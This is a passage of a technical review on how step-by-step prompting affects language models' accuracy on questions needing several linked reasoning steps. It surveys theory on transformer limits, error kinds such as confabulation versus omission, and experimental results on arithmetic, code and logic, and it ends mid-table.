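# Step-by-step prompting and reasoning depth in language models: accuracy on multi-step questions and the shift from confabulation to omission

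## Reasoning depth, step-by-step prompting and the kinds of error

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models tend to answer less accurately as a question needs more linked steps (its depth), and since 2021 the usual remedy has been to make the model write out its intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers disagree on whether this prevents the loss of accuracy. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) worked mainly with arithmetic, code and general-knowledge questions and described accuracy under step-by-step prompting as "approximately depth-invariant". In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) tested several models on questions about patients' medical records and found that accuracy fell with depth about as steeply with written reasoning as without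 it, though one prompt sharply shifted the errors from invented facts to missing answers. The two studies differ in their questions, their models, how they get the models to produce steps, and how they score a refusal. Some of the disagreement may be real and some may come from these differences in measurement, and fairly exact terms are needed to tell which.

### A three-step question and four wrong answers

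Take a short note from an invented company:

> Order 52 is for one pump. The Gdansk plant makes the pumps and the Turin plant makes the valves. Gdansk shuts on 3 and 4 July. Turin shuts on 10 August.

Reasoning depth, or hop count, is the number of linked steps needed to answer a question, where each step uses the result of an earlier one. For example, the question "On which days does the plant that makes the item in order 52 shut?" has a depth of three. A reader has to find that the order is for a pump, then that Gdansk makes pumps, then that Gdansk shuts on 3 and 4 July. Asking when the plant that makes pumps shuts reduces the depth to two, and asking when Gdansk shuts reduces it to one, but the answer and the sentence that contains it stay the same. The depth penalty is the fall in accuracy as depth increases across such a series of questions.

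A question can be wider without being deeper. "When does each plant shut?" takes two sentences of the note to answer, but neither depends on the other. Real questions are seldom this easy to classify, so researchers use proxies for depth, such as the number of calculations in a word problem or a rater's judgement. These proxies can also pick up width. For example, the top level of Basu's four-level scale includes summaries that draw on four or more parts of a record, which may require a lot of reading but few dependent steps.

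A model can get the question about order 52 wrong in several ways.

| Response | Kind of error | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It shuts on 12 June." | Confabulation | The note contains no such date |
| "I cannot tell from this note." | Abstention | The note contains everything needed |
| "It shuts on 3 July." | Incompleteness | One of the two days is missing |
| "Order 52 is for a pump. Gdansk makes pumps and Turin makes valves. So the plant is Turin, which shuts on 10 August." | Reasoning error | Every fact is right and the conclusion is wrong |

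Most researchers call confabulation "hallucination". Abstention and incompleteness are both omissions, and studies often count them together. But an abstention such as "I cannot tell" shows the reader that something is missing, while an incomplete answer such as "3 July" looks finished.

Studies don't define "omission" consistently either. Basu had a second language model mark the answers and told it to count a failure to answer, a refusal, or an empty or irrelevant response as an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a study of how people read a model's written reasoning, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) use the word for a skipped premise or step in a chain that still looks plausible. If a model writes that order 52 is for a pump and that the plant therefore shuts on 3 and 4 July, without mentioning Gdansk, the response contains an omission by Park and colleagues' definition but is a correct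 answer by Basu's. Omission rates from the two studies therefore measure different things.

Errors are also harder to sort when a response gives no explanation. Without its explanation, the last response in the table would be only "10 August", and a marker could not tell whether the model had confused the two plants or picked a date at random from the note. Step-by-step text changes what a marker can see as well as what the model does, so when prompts are compared, part of any change in the recorded mix of errors could come from the marking.

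Accuracy and the mix of errors can also change independently. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, confabulate on 30 and abstain on 10. With a new prompt, it might still answer 60 correctly but confabulate on only 10 and abstain on 30. Its accuracy would be the same, but the answers it did give would be more reliable.

### Four ways of asking

In direct answering, the model must give its answer, such as "3 and 4 July", without first writing intermediate steps. Researchers enforce this with varying strictness. Kurtulush capped the output at 32 tokens for school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, which leaves no room for working. Basu instructed the model to "Answer concisely", which still allows a step or two.

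Chain-of-thought prompting uses an instruction or a set of worked examples to make the model write its steps before answering. In its plain form, the model chooses the steps. For order 52, it might write that the item is a pump, that pumps come from Gdansk, and so on, or it might name the plant without writing those steps.

A structured prompt fixes the steps. Basu's had four: identify the information needed, find and quote the relevant entries, trace the chain from evidence to conclusion, and state the answer. For order 52, the model would have to quote the sentence that names the plant before going further. If it found none, it would have an obvious place to stop. A plain prompt has no such place, so one might expect a structured prompt to produce more abstentions, including some where the sentence was there and the model missed it.

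Trained reasoning, which some companies sell as extended thinking, needs no step-by-step instruction because the developer has trained the model to write out steps before its answer. A user can usually set an upper limit on this text, but the model may stop far short of it, so a high limit doesn't show that the model reasoned at length. Kurtulush excluded such models, saying that their hidden reasoning phase calls for a different experimental design. A short cap on the output tests direct answering only if the model can't reason outside that output.

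A result for one of these methods need not hold for another. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave one model the same multi-step arithmetic problems in several ways. It solved 17.7% when asked for the answer alone, 78.7% when prompted with "Let's think step by step", and 93.0% when given eight worked examples with their steps written out. The wording of the examples matters too. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had three members of their team write worked examples for a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. The model scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50%, the level expected from guessing, when it answered directly. Since two sets of examples for one toy puzzle can lead to scores 28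 points apart, a null result for a single prompt is weak evidence about prompting in general.

### Scratchpads and chains of thought

The idea of having a language model show its working has roots in older research on program execution and word problems. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) proposed that models fail at multi-step calculation partly because they must do it in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers. Each pass has a fixed amount of computation, so a hard sum gets no more than an easy one. Their remedy was a scratchpad, text where the model writes intermediate results and can read them back. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and finally 86.

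Nye and colleagues mostly taught this by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as their size increased. On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% after fine-tuning, and from 8.8% to 20.1% when the model had only four worked examples in its prompt. The scratchpad did worse when the team trained a model to predict the output of real Python programs using a small set of them, solving 5.1% of tasks compared with 10.3% for the direct version. With much more training data, the scratchpad version overtook the direct version and solved 26.6%. As a next step, the team suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers and learns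 for itself how to use the scratchpad. Later work on training models to reason has taken much the same approach.

Wei and colleagues got models to reason in steps without further training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps in ordinary sentences, and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. They also tested two variations. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens but no intermediate results. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did better than direct answering, so extra computing time alone does not explain the gain. The model seems to need to write the intermediate results before the answer, so that later steps can use them.

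In 2022, step-by-step prompting worked only in very large models, and it lowered accuracy in most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It has since worked in smaller models too. Kurtulush measured gains of about 60 and 68 points on GSM8K with models of 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, respectively.

Kojima and colleagues then showed that one general sentence could replace the examples, though it worked less well. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought. It describes a scratchpad as a managed workspace for storing and reusing results, and a chain of thought as values that merely appear in sequence. Kurtulush treats the two as equivalent in mechanism. For reasoning depth, the similarity matters more than the difference, because with either technique the model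 can read the result of step one during step two.

### Level and slope

Flattening means that the depth penalty is smaller under one condition than under another. This is a claim about slopes, and is easily confused with the claim that a prompt raises accuracy. The invented figures below show the percentage of questions one model gets right when it answers directly and when it is given each of two step-by-step prompts.

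| Steps needed | Direct answering | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 99 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 98 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 97 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 96 |
| Points lost per added step | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Growth in error rate, one step to four | 2.5 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Odds ratio per hop | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Prompt A is ten points more accurate than direct answering at every depth, so accuracy still falls just as much as depth increases. Average accuracy alone would show a clear improvement but not this depth penalty.

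Prompt B cuts the loss per step from ten points to one, but its error rate still grows fourfold between one step and four, from 1% to 4%. Odds, which are right answers divided by wrong ones, give a similar picture. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4, and 50% means odds of 1. The odds ratio per hop is the factor by which the odds change with each added step, and a value of 1 means no depth penalty. Averaged over the three added steps, it is 0.63 for direct answering and 0.62 for prompt B. On this scale, prompt B does not flatten the decline with depth, and prompt A makes it steeper.

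Percentage points and odds are both valid scales. Percentage points give the number of extra questions that go wrong in every hundred, which is what users notice. Odds are better for comparing conditions that start from very different levels, because there is little room for a difference in points near 100%. But a study that reports points and one that reports odds can reach different conclusions about flattening from identical data. Kurtulush reports the gains from prompting in percentage points, while Basu's main test uses odds ratios. Nearly level accuracy over a short range is also weak evidence about accuracy over a long one. Prompt B's figures are what we would expect if each step independently succeeded 99% of the time, and at that rate the model would answer only 67% of forty-step questions correctly.

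Wei and colleagues' results contain both patterns. On word problems that need a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. On multi-step problems it scored 94.7% with the prompt and 42.2% without. The prompt therefore flattened the decline in accuracy on any scale, although the two sets of problems may differ in more than depth. Their last-letter task, in which the model had to join the final letters of the words in a name, shows the opposite pattern. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model got about 99% right for two words, 94.8% for three and 63.0% for four. With direct answering, it got 7.6% right for two words and failed on longer names. In percentage points, the prompt raised accuracy at every length but made it fall much more steeply as names got longer, because direct answering was already near zero and had little room to fall. The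 worked examples also contained only two-word names, so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliar length rather than depth.

### When "I cannot tell" is the right answer

The table of wrong responses counts abstention as an error because the note contains the answer. If the sentence "Gdansk shuts on 3 and 4 July" were deleted and the question asked again, "I cannot tell from this note" would be the correct response. Answering "It shuts on 3 and 4 July" would then be a confabulation, even if the plant does shut on those days, because nothing the model was given would support it.

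Leaving refusals out of the count makes accuracy easy to inflate. A model that correctly answers the 20 easiest of 100 questions and declines the other 80 would score 100%, and its depth penalty would vanish because it never attempted a deep question. Scoring refusals on answerable questions as errors prevents this, but it may seem harsh because it treats a cautious "I cannot tell" as being as bad as an invented "12 June". A study therefore has to report the kinds of error alongside accuracy to detect a shift between invented answers and refusals.

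The scoring also depends on checking that the text given to the model contains the evidence. Basu's marking scheme counted every refusal as an error of omission, but the models saw each medical record cut to 8,000 characters. Where the cut removed the evidence, a correct refusal was still scored as an error.

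## What theory predicts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Theorists have proved limits on what such a stack can compute before the model writes anything. These limits are a reason to expect that models will fail on questions that require many reasoning steps if they answer directly, and that writing out the steps will help. Even with written steps, accuracy will probably still fall as questions require more of them, because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

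### One pass through the layers

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for the token at each position in the text. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and a small network then processes the result. All positions do this at once, using only the output of the layer below. Information can therefore move between positions at most once per layer, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but no layers.

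To answer the three-step question about order 52 directly, a model has to connect the order to the pump in one layer, connect the pump to Gdansk in a later layer, and look up the dates in a layer above that. A model dozens of layers deep has enough layers for this, but it must have learned to do the look-ups in the right sequence. If a question needs more look-ups than the model has layers, the model may not be able to answer it directly.

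If the model writes "Gdansk" first, the next pass starts again from the bottom layer with two of the three steps already done. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the number of layers stays fixed, but the number of passes can grow with the length of the input.

### Problems that need written steps

Theorists study what a transformer can compute in one forward pass by comparing it to a circuit of logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Earlier work showed that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill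 and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how far intermediate steps extend this range.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

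A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. For example, it could track the order of five different cups through a long list of swaps, with each possible order as a state. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer writes one state per token. At each step it reads the last state it wrote, looks up the next swap in the input, and writes the new order. Without written steps, it would have to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, which is impossible if, as most complexity theorists believe, TC0 is smaller than the class NC1.

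The limits in the first two rows hold for transformers whose internal numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. The abilities in the last two rows need more assumptions: attention that averages evenly over the positions it selects, positions that can't attend to themselves, and a slightly modified normalisation step. These results also show only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. The classes describe how the number of written steps grows with prompt length, so a single case can't show which class applies. Ten steps on a thousand-token prompt could fit either logarithmic or linear growth.

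Hop count can also overstate the depth a question requires. The answer to the 2022 coin puzzle depends only on whether the number of flips is odd. A person might work through the flips one at a time, but majority gates can count them at a fixed depth however long the list is. No similar shortcut is known for the cup puzzle, because the order of the swaps matters.

Research by He and colleagues moved from what a transformer could do to what a trained one can do without its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it. They proved that if someone lets a model write its chain and then replaces the chain with filler or a restatement of the question, accuracy can't exceed that ceiling, however the developer trained the model. This fits the 2022 finding that a row of dots in place of the steps brought no gain.

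They also erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the work was too deep for one pass. Finished chains often state the answer, so part of the loss may come from deleting it.

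### Looking up one fact through another

The cup-swapping result depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit without such a conjecture, but only for a single layer. The prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n people, and asks for the profession of John's mother. A single layer has to summarise the list of professions at the same time as it identifies John's mother. If the summary has fewer bits than the list, two different lists must produce the same summary, and the model will answer some question wrongly for at least one of them.

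The summary holds at most H(d+1)p bits, where H is the number of attention heads (units that work in parallel), d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the bits per number. Storing the list takes n log n bits, with the logarithm in base two. If H(d+1)p is smaller than n log n by R bits, the layer must sometimes fail, and its chance of answering wrongly on a random list and question is at least R/(3n log n).

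Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Kurtulush later tested, has 32 heads per layer with 128 numbers each, at 16 bits. A single layer of that width could pass on 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies from about 5,300 names. With 10,000 names, the layer must get at least 17% of questions wrong. The minimum error rate that the formula guarantees never exceeds one in three. Peng and colleagues add that the same argument covers a single look-up, such as where Einstein was born, if the answer must appear at the last token of the question. The theorem therefore concerns how much information one layer can pass on, as well as two-step questions.

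Their second theorem covers a single layer that uses chain of thought. When a question applies a function to its own output many times, the number of written steps the layer needs grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)). Written steps help, but a short chain isn't always enough. The constant in the proof is about one hundredth, so for a layer as wide as Llama's, the formula doesn't require any steps unless the function has more than 650 million entries.

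Real models have many layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that needs no unproved conjecture. Their task chains L look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the prompt gives the tables in an awkward order. In the pump example, the shutdown dates would come first, then the plants, then the order, then the question. A position can't see what comes after it, so the part of the prompt that holds the dates has no way of knowing which plant matters. A transformer with L layers can't solve this task whenever

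H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt and L is no larger than roughly log log n. One more layer is enough to solve it with a small network, and so is a single layer that writes L steps. That is a very large gain from written steps, and Chen and colleagues proved it outright.

The bound applies only when n, the number of tokens in the prompt, is at least (H × d × p)^(2^(4L)). For the models in his experiment, Kurtulush calculated minimums of about 10^(10^34) tokens for the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B and about 10^(10^78) for the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B. His prompts had hundreds or thousands of tokens. Even a single layer as wide as Qwen-2.5-7B's would need a prompt of about 10^76 tokens. He therefore treats the theorem as motivation for his experiment and makes no numerical prediction from it.

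The theorem also concerns much longer chains than a four-step question. For a 28-layer model, it concerns 28 linked look-ups, and the companion result shows that 28 layers are enough for 27. So none of these theorems rules out such a model answering a four-step question in one pass. If it fails, the more likely reason is that training didn't produce the circuit for it.

### Chain of thought as added logical depth

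*Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses logical depth, a concept from the computer scientist Charles Bennett, instead of circuits. The logical depth of an answer is roughly the time that the shortest programs need to produce it. For instance, the sum of 32 small numbers is only a few digits long but takes some work to find. Wang and colleagues treat the number of written steps as a limit on working time. If 30% of questions need more steps than the limit allows, even the best model should get about 30% wrong. Once the limit is high enough for every question, lack of time no longer forces any errors, though the model may still make them for other reasons.

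They call this proposition stylised and informal, and it assumes the model uses a general procedure rather than memorised answers. To test it, they gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of 4 to 32 integers to add. When the model answered directly, its accuracy fell from 34.4% on four numbers to 1.2% on 32. Writing out every running total raised these figures to 100% and 57.6%. When the model was given its own first four running totals for a list of 32 and had to answer without writing more, it got none right.

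The pattern matches the proposition's prediction, but the cause is less certain. Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can add a list of integers, so no theorem about TC0 implies that a direct answer must fail here. The model had not learned to add the list directly. The experiment supports the idea that written steps let a model apply a procedure it has learned one step at a time, but it doesn't show that the architecture made those steps necessary.

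### When each step can fail

If each written step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then all k steps of a chain succeed with probability p^k. At p = 0.98, a seven-step chain succeeds with probability 0.98^7, or about 0.87. At p = 0.90, even a four-step chain succeeds with probability of only 0.90^4, or about 0.66.

As with the invented prompt B, the penalty for each added step is small in percentage points but large in odds. At p = 0.98, each added step lowers accuracy by less than two points, but the odds of a correct answer fall from 49 for one step to about 6.6 for seven, an average odds ratio of 0.72 per hop. Making each step more reliable doesn't remove this effect, because as long as errors are rare, two steps fail about twice as often as one, which roughly halves the odds.

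The model's accuracy on sums in Wang and colleagues' experiment nearly fits this rule. A constant p of 0.982 predicts accuracies of 86%, 75% and 56% for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, and the model scored 85.8%, 75.0% and 57.6%. The rule does worse for four numbers, where it predicts 93% and the model made no mistakes. The close match may also be partly luck, because some of the apparent arithmetic errors were incomplete or unreadable chains, which Wang and colleagues counted as wrong. These made up 27% of chains on the longest lists, and accuracy among the complete chains for those lists was 78.5%.

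*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each factor is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were, and the factors can differ. Four steps that succeed 99%, 99%, 99% and 63% of the time have the same average as four at 90%, but the chain succeeds 61% of the time instead of 66%, and nearly all the loss comes from the 63% step. When steps are this uneven, which steps a question contains can matter more than how many it has.

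Accuracy can stay the same as questions require more steps if a model's errors occur together. Suppose a model misreads one note in ten, gets every step wrong on that note, and makes no mistakes on the other nine. It gets each step right 90% of the time, and it also gets a chain of four or forty steps right 90% of the time. Nearly constant accuracy across depths can therefore mean that a model's errors are concentrated in a few notes, even if its individual steps are no more accurate than another model's.

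Correction raises accuracy if it doesn't spoil too many good steps. If a model gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes before going on, its effective rate per step is 95%, and a four-step chain succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 66% without correction. If the same checking also turns one correct step in twenty into a wrong one, the rate per step drops to 90.5% and the chain succeeds only 67% of the time. Wan and colleagues leave correction out, since they count a chain as successful only if every step is right. A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong step, so multiplying the success rates of the steps can underestimate final accuracy.

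### A bound from information

The Fano-style bound in Wan and colleagues' title, named after an inequality in information theory, is a limit of capacity. By "single pass" they mean one call to the model with its written reasoning included, whereas the circuit theorems concern one forward pass. Their bound compares two amounts of information, measured in bits. The demand β is the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the context, and the capacity C is the information in the model's whole output. When all candidate answers are about equally likely,

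accuracy ≤ min{1, (C + 1)/β}.

Choosing among 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits, and an output that carried only 4 bits could be right at most half the time. For an output that carries C bits, the bound allows perfect accuracy on questions that demand up to C + 1 bits. Beyond that point the maximum accuracy falls, which Wan and colleagues call an accuracy cliff. The theorem doesn't cover hops, but they assume that demand grows with context length and is multiplied by a constant factor for each extra hop. Under that assumption, deep questions soon demand more than C + 1 bits.

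Applying the bound to questions like the one about order 52 raises a more basic problem. The note fully determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains in Shannon's sense, which the theorem uses. β is then zero, and the bound permits perfect accuracy at any depth. The bound becomes restrictive only if β is read as the difficulty of finding the answer for a limited reader, which is a different quantity. The bound is therefore best taken as an illustration of overload. As a remedy, it suggests splitting a deep question into separate calls and carrying forward only the result of each.

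### How many steps are best

If one long leap is error-prone and many small steps add up their errors, there may be a best length in between. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) derive one in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the error grows as N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions the model needs to represent its input. A chain replaces this with a series of smaller choices, whose errors add up. If every step has the same number of options, the total error is lowest at

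n* = (2/d) ln N steps.

Take 10,000 possible answers and d = 4. With the error measured in arbitrary units, their formula gives the following.

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 25.2 |

The first split gives most of the benefit, and beyond about five steps the error slowly rises again. With only four possible answers, a direct choice has a relative error of 2 and two steps have 2.8, so written reasoning increases the error even with a single split. In this model, the possible gain depends on the number of possible answers, not the number of hops.

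The derivation assumes that the model can recognise the plausible next steps and errs only in choosing among them, and it adds up errors without correction. Nadgir and colleagues varied the prompts of Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 on mathematics problems and usually found the lowest error at an intermediate length, but they say this doesn't prove an optimum exists. For one set of competition problems, they chose the difficulty grouping that gave the clearest signal, and the hardest group still showed no clear best length.

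Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result statistically in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*. They divide the error into a part from inferring the task from the worked examples and a part from the model's training. More examples shrink the first part exponentially but can't reduce the second. On average, examples with steps do at least as well as examples without, but they can do worse on a particular task if the steps carry little information about the answer.

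### Capacity, reliability and kinds of error

Writing out steps can let a model solve problems too deep for a single pass by spreading the work over many passes, but the model still has to get each step right. Accuracy should therefore fall much more slowly with depth on tasks such as school arithmetic, where each step is easy but the whole problem is too deep for one pass. Where a single step is hard, such as finding the right entry in a long record, accuracy could fall with depth about as fast as it does without written steps.

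No theorem here predicts whether a failure will be a confabulation or an omission. They all class answers only as right or wrong, so "12 June" and "I cannot tell" count as the same failure. Peng and colleagues present their work as a search for the causes of hallucination, but by their definition a layer fails whether it outputs an invented profession for the mother or none at all. They argue informally that a model must produce some next token even when none is likely, and that one bad token can lead to more. This would favour confabulation, but "I cannot tell" is also a string of tokens. How readily a model writes it depends on its training and prompt, and only experiments can measure that.

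## Experiments with arithmetic, code and logic

Kurtulush's experiment on school arithmetic largely matches what the theory suggests. With written steps, accuracy barely fell over the depths he could test. Other teams tested longer chains and found that accuracy does fall, within a few moves in one puzzle and after about two thousand additions in another task.

### Three open models and five benchmarks

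Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B, none of which was trained as a reasoning model. He gave each model 800 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). He also used HumanEval, which has 164 tasks that each ask for a short Python function.

Every model answered every question twice, once directly and once with chain-of-thought prompting. He capped direct answers at 32 tokens, or 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval to leave room for the function, and chain-of-thought answers at 2,048. He registered his hypotheses publicly in May 2026, before he had most of the data, and disclosed that he had already seen the 7B model's overall scores on GSM8K and MMLU. He expected written steps to help greatly on the two mathematics benchmarks and to have no effect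 or do some harm on MMLU and ARC.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with direct answering and then with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
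| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Kurtulush also reports a correlation of 0.66 between a benchmark's depth and the gain from written steps. But he gave the benchmarks only two depth values, four for mathematics and code and one for the rest, so the correlation compares two groups and provides little evidence about how the gain changes as depth increases. The evidence on slopes comes from sorting the questions within each benchmark.

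### Accuracy by depth

As a proxy for depth, Kurtulush counted calculator steps for GSM8K and equations for MATH, and measured how deeply the code is nested for HumanEval. The counts are rough, since GSM8K problems are supposed to take at least two steps but he counted only one in 48 of the 800. All the MMLU and ARC questions had a depth of one, so they can't show a trend with depth.

These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on the two mathematics benchmarks.

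| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: number of questions | 231 | 336 | 175 | 52 |
| MATH: direct answering | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH: chain of thought | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K: number of questions | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |
| GSM8K: direct answering | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K: chain of thought | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
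| GSM8K: errors with chain of thought | 1 | 23 | 25 | 1 |

On MATH, the model's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points between the shallowest and deepest groups of questions when it answered directly, but by less than six when it wrote out its steps. The odds of a correct answer fell to 0.22 of their starting value with direct answers and to 0.63 with written steps, so the prompt reduced the decline on both scales. The deepest group had only 52 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for its 82.7% accuracy with written steps runs from about 70% to 91%. The true loss with written steps could be close to zero or well over ten points.

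The end values for GSM8K are much weaker evidence. Under chain-of-thought prompting, each reflects a single error, one out of 48 questions and the other out of 14. A second error among the 14 would have lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 85.7%, and the confidence interval for the 92.9% runs from about 69% to 99%.

The two middle groups contain 738 questions and give a better test. From the shallower group to the deeper one, accuracy fell 36 points with direct answering and 3.3 points with written steps (from a 5.2% error rate to 8.5%). The odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 5.3 with direct answering and 1.7 with written steps. If depth had no effect with written steps, a difference of at least 3.3 points would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. But the results also fit a small, constant error rate per step. If the groups average 2.5 and 5 steps, a 5.2% error rate in the first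 implies about 10% in the second, which is within sampling error of the observed 8.5%.

Accuracy with step-by-step prompting can therefore fairly be called "approximately depth-invariant" when measured in percentage points over a range of about seven steps. The evidence that this prompting greatly flattens the decline in accuracy with depth is much stronger than the evidence that it eliminates the decline, though Basu did not find the flattening on medical records.

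For code, the published figures by depth are unusable. They show Qwen-2.5-32B falling from 28.6% to zero under direct answering as nesting increases. Their average over all tasks is 15.9%, the same overall score that Kurtulush withdrew in an appendix because leftover end-of-text markers had made correct programs crash. The corrected score is 62.2%, but the table by depth appears to predate the correction. This leaves only two of the three benchmarks to support the claim of a gradient.

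### Memory, output caps and extra computation

The models may have seen GSM8K during training, so they could be recalling some answers instead of working them out. To check, Kurtulush reran the test on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of the GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. No score moved by more than ten points, and written steps raised accuracy by 65, 65 and 60 points, compared with 68, 60 and 54 on GSM8K. Remembered answers can't explain gains of that size on changed problems. He didn't sort the GSM-Symbolic results by depth, though, so the check supports the finding that written steps raise accuracy but doesn't test how accuracy changes with depth.

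The low direct scores on easy questions are another concern. Qwen-2.5-32B answered only 54.2% of the one-step GSM8K problems correctly, whereas the much older PaLM 540B got 94.1% of single-operation problems right without writing any steps in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The calculator count may miss some steps, or the model may sometimes have started to write out its working and run into the cap. Kurtulush argues that 32 tokens are enough because the models did well on MMLU and ARC under the same cap, but those questions need only a letter. He has published the raw outputs, so anyone can check how often the model's working was cut off.

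Token limits can create a false collapse in accuracy. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) tested GPT-4o on logic chains, at first with a limit of 256 tokens. The model scored 44% on one unfamiliar operator because it was reaching the limit before it could state its answer. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, it scored 100%.

The near-zero effect on MMLU and ARC also has more than one possible explanation. The questions may need little step-by-step work, or they may have appeared in the models' training data, and direct scores of up to 94.5% left little room for improvement. Kurtulush had predicted possible harm but found none. An early draft reported large losses, but only because his scoring program took the first capital letter in the response as the answer. When a model went through the options in order, that letter was usually A.

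The only significant loss was on HumanEval, where chain-of-thought prompting lowered the 7B model's score by 28.7 points but raised the 32B model's by 23.2. Kurtulush doesn't explain the loss, but notes that a 256-token cap leaves room for a whole function, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining it first. Oddly, the 7B model beat the 32B model by 12 points when both answered directly. Output format may still be affecting these scores.

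His design can't separate the effect of the steps' content from the effect of the extra computing time, because the chain-of-thought condition allows more of both. He accepts that the results fit either explanation. Wei and colleagues' test with a row of dots suggests that extra time alone is not enough, but they used older models.

### Logic chains of up to ten steps

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers handle multi-step tasks by matching pieces of calculations they have already seen. If so, models should make more errors with unfamiliar rules as chains grow longer. Rao and colleagues tested this idea on newer models. They defined logical operators by truth tables, gave some of them invented names, and asked five models to evaluate chains such as ((A BLIF B) BLIF C), where "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. The test had 50 questions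 for each operator at each depth.

The table shows accuracy on the four operators with both an invented name and unfamiliar logic.

| Model | 2 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
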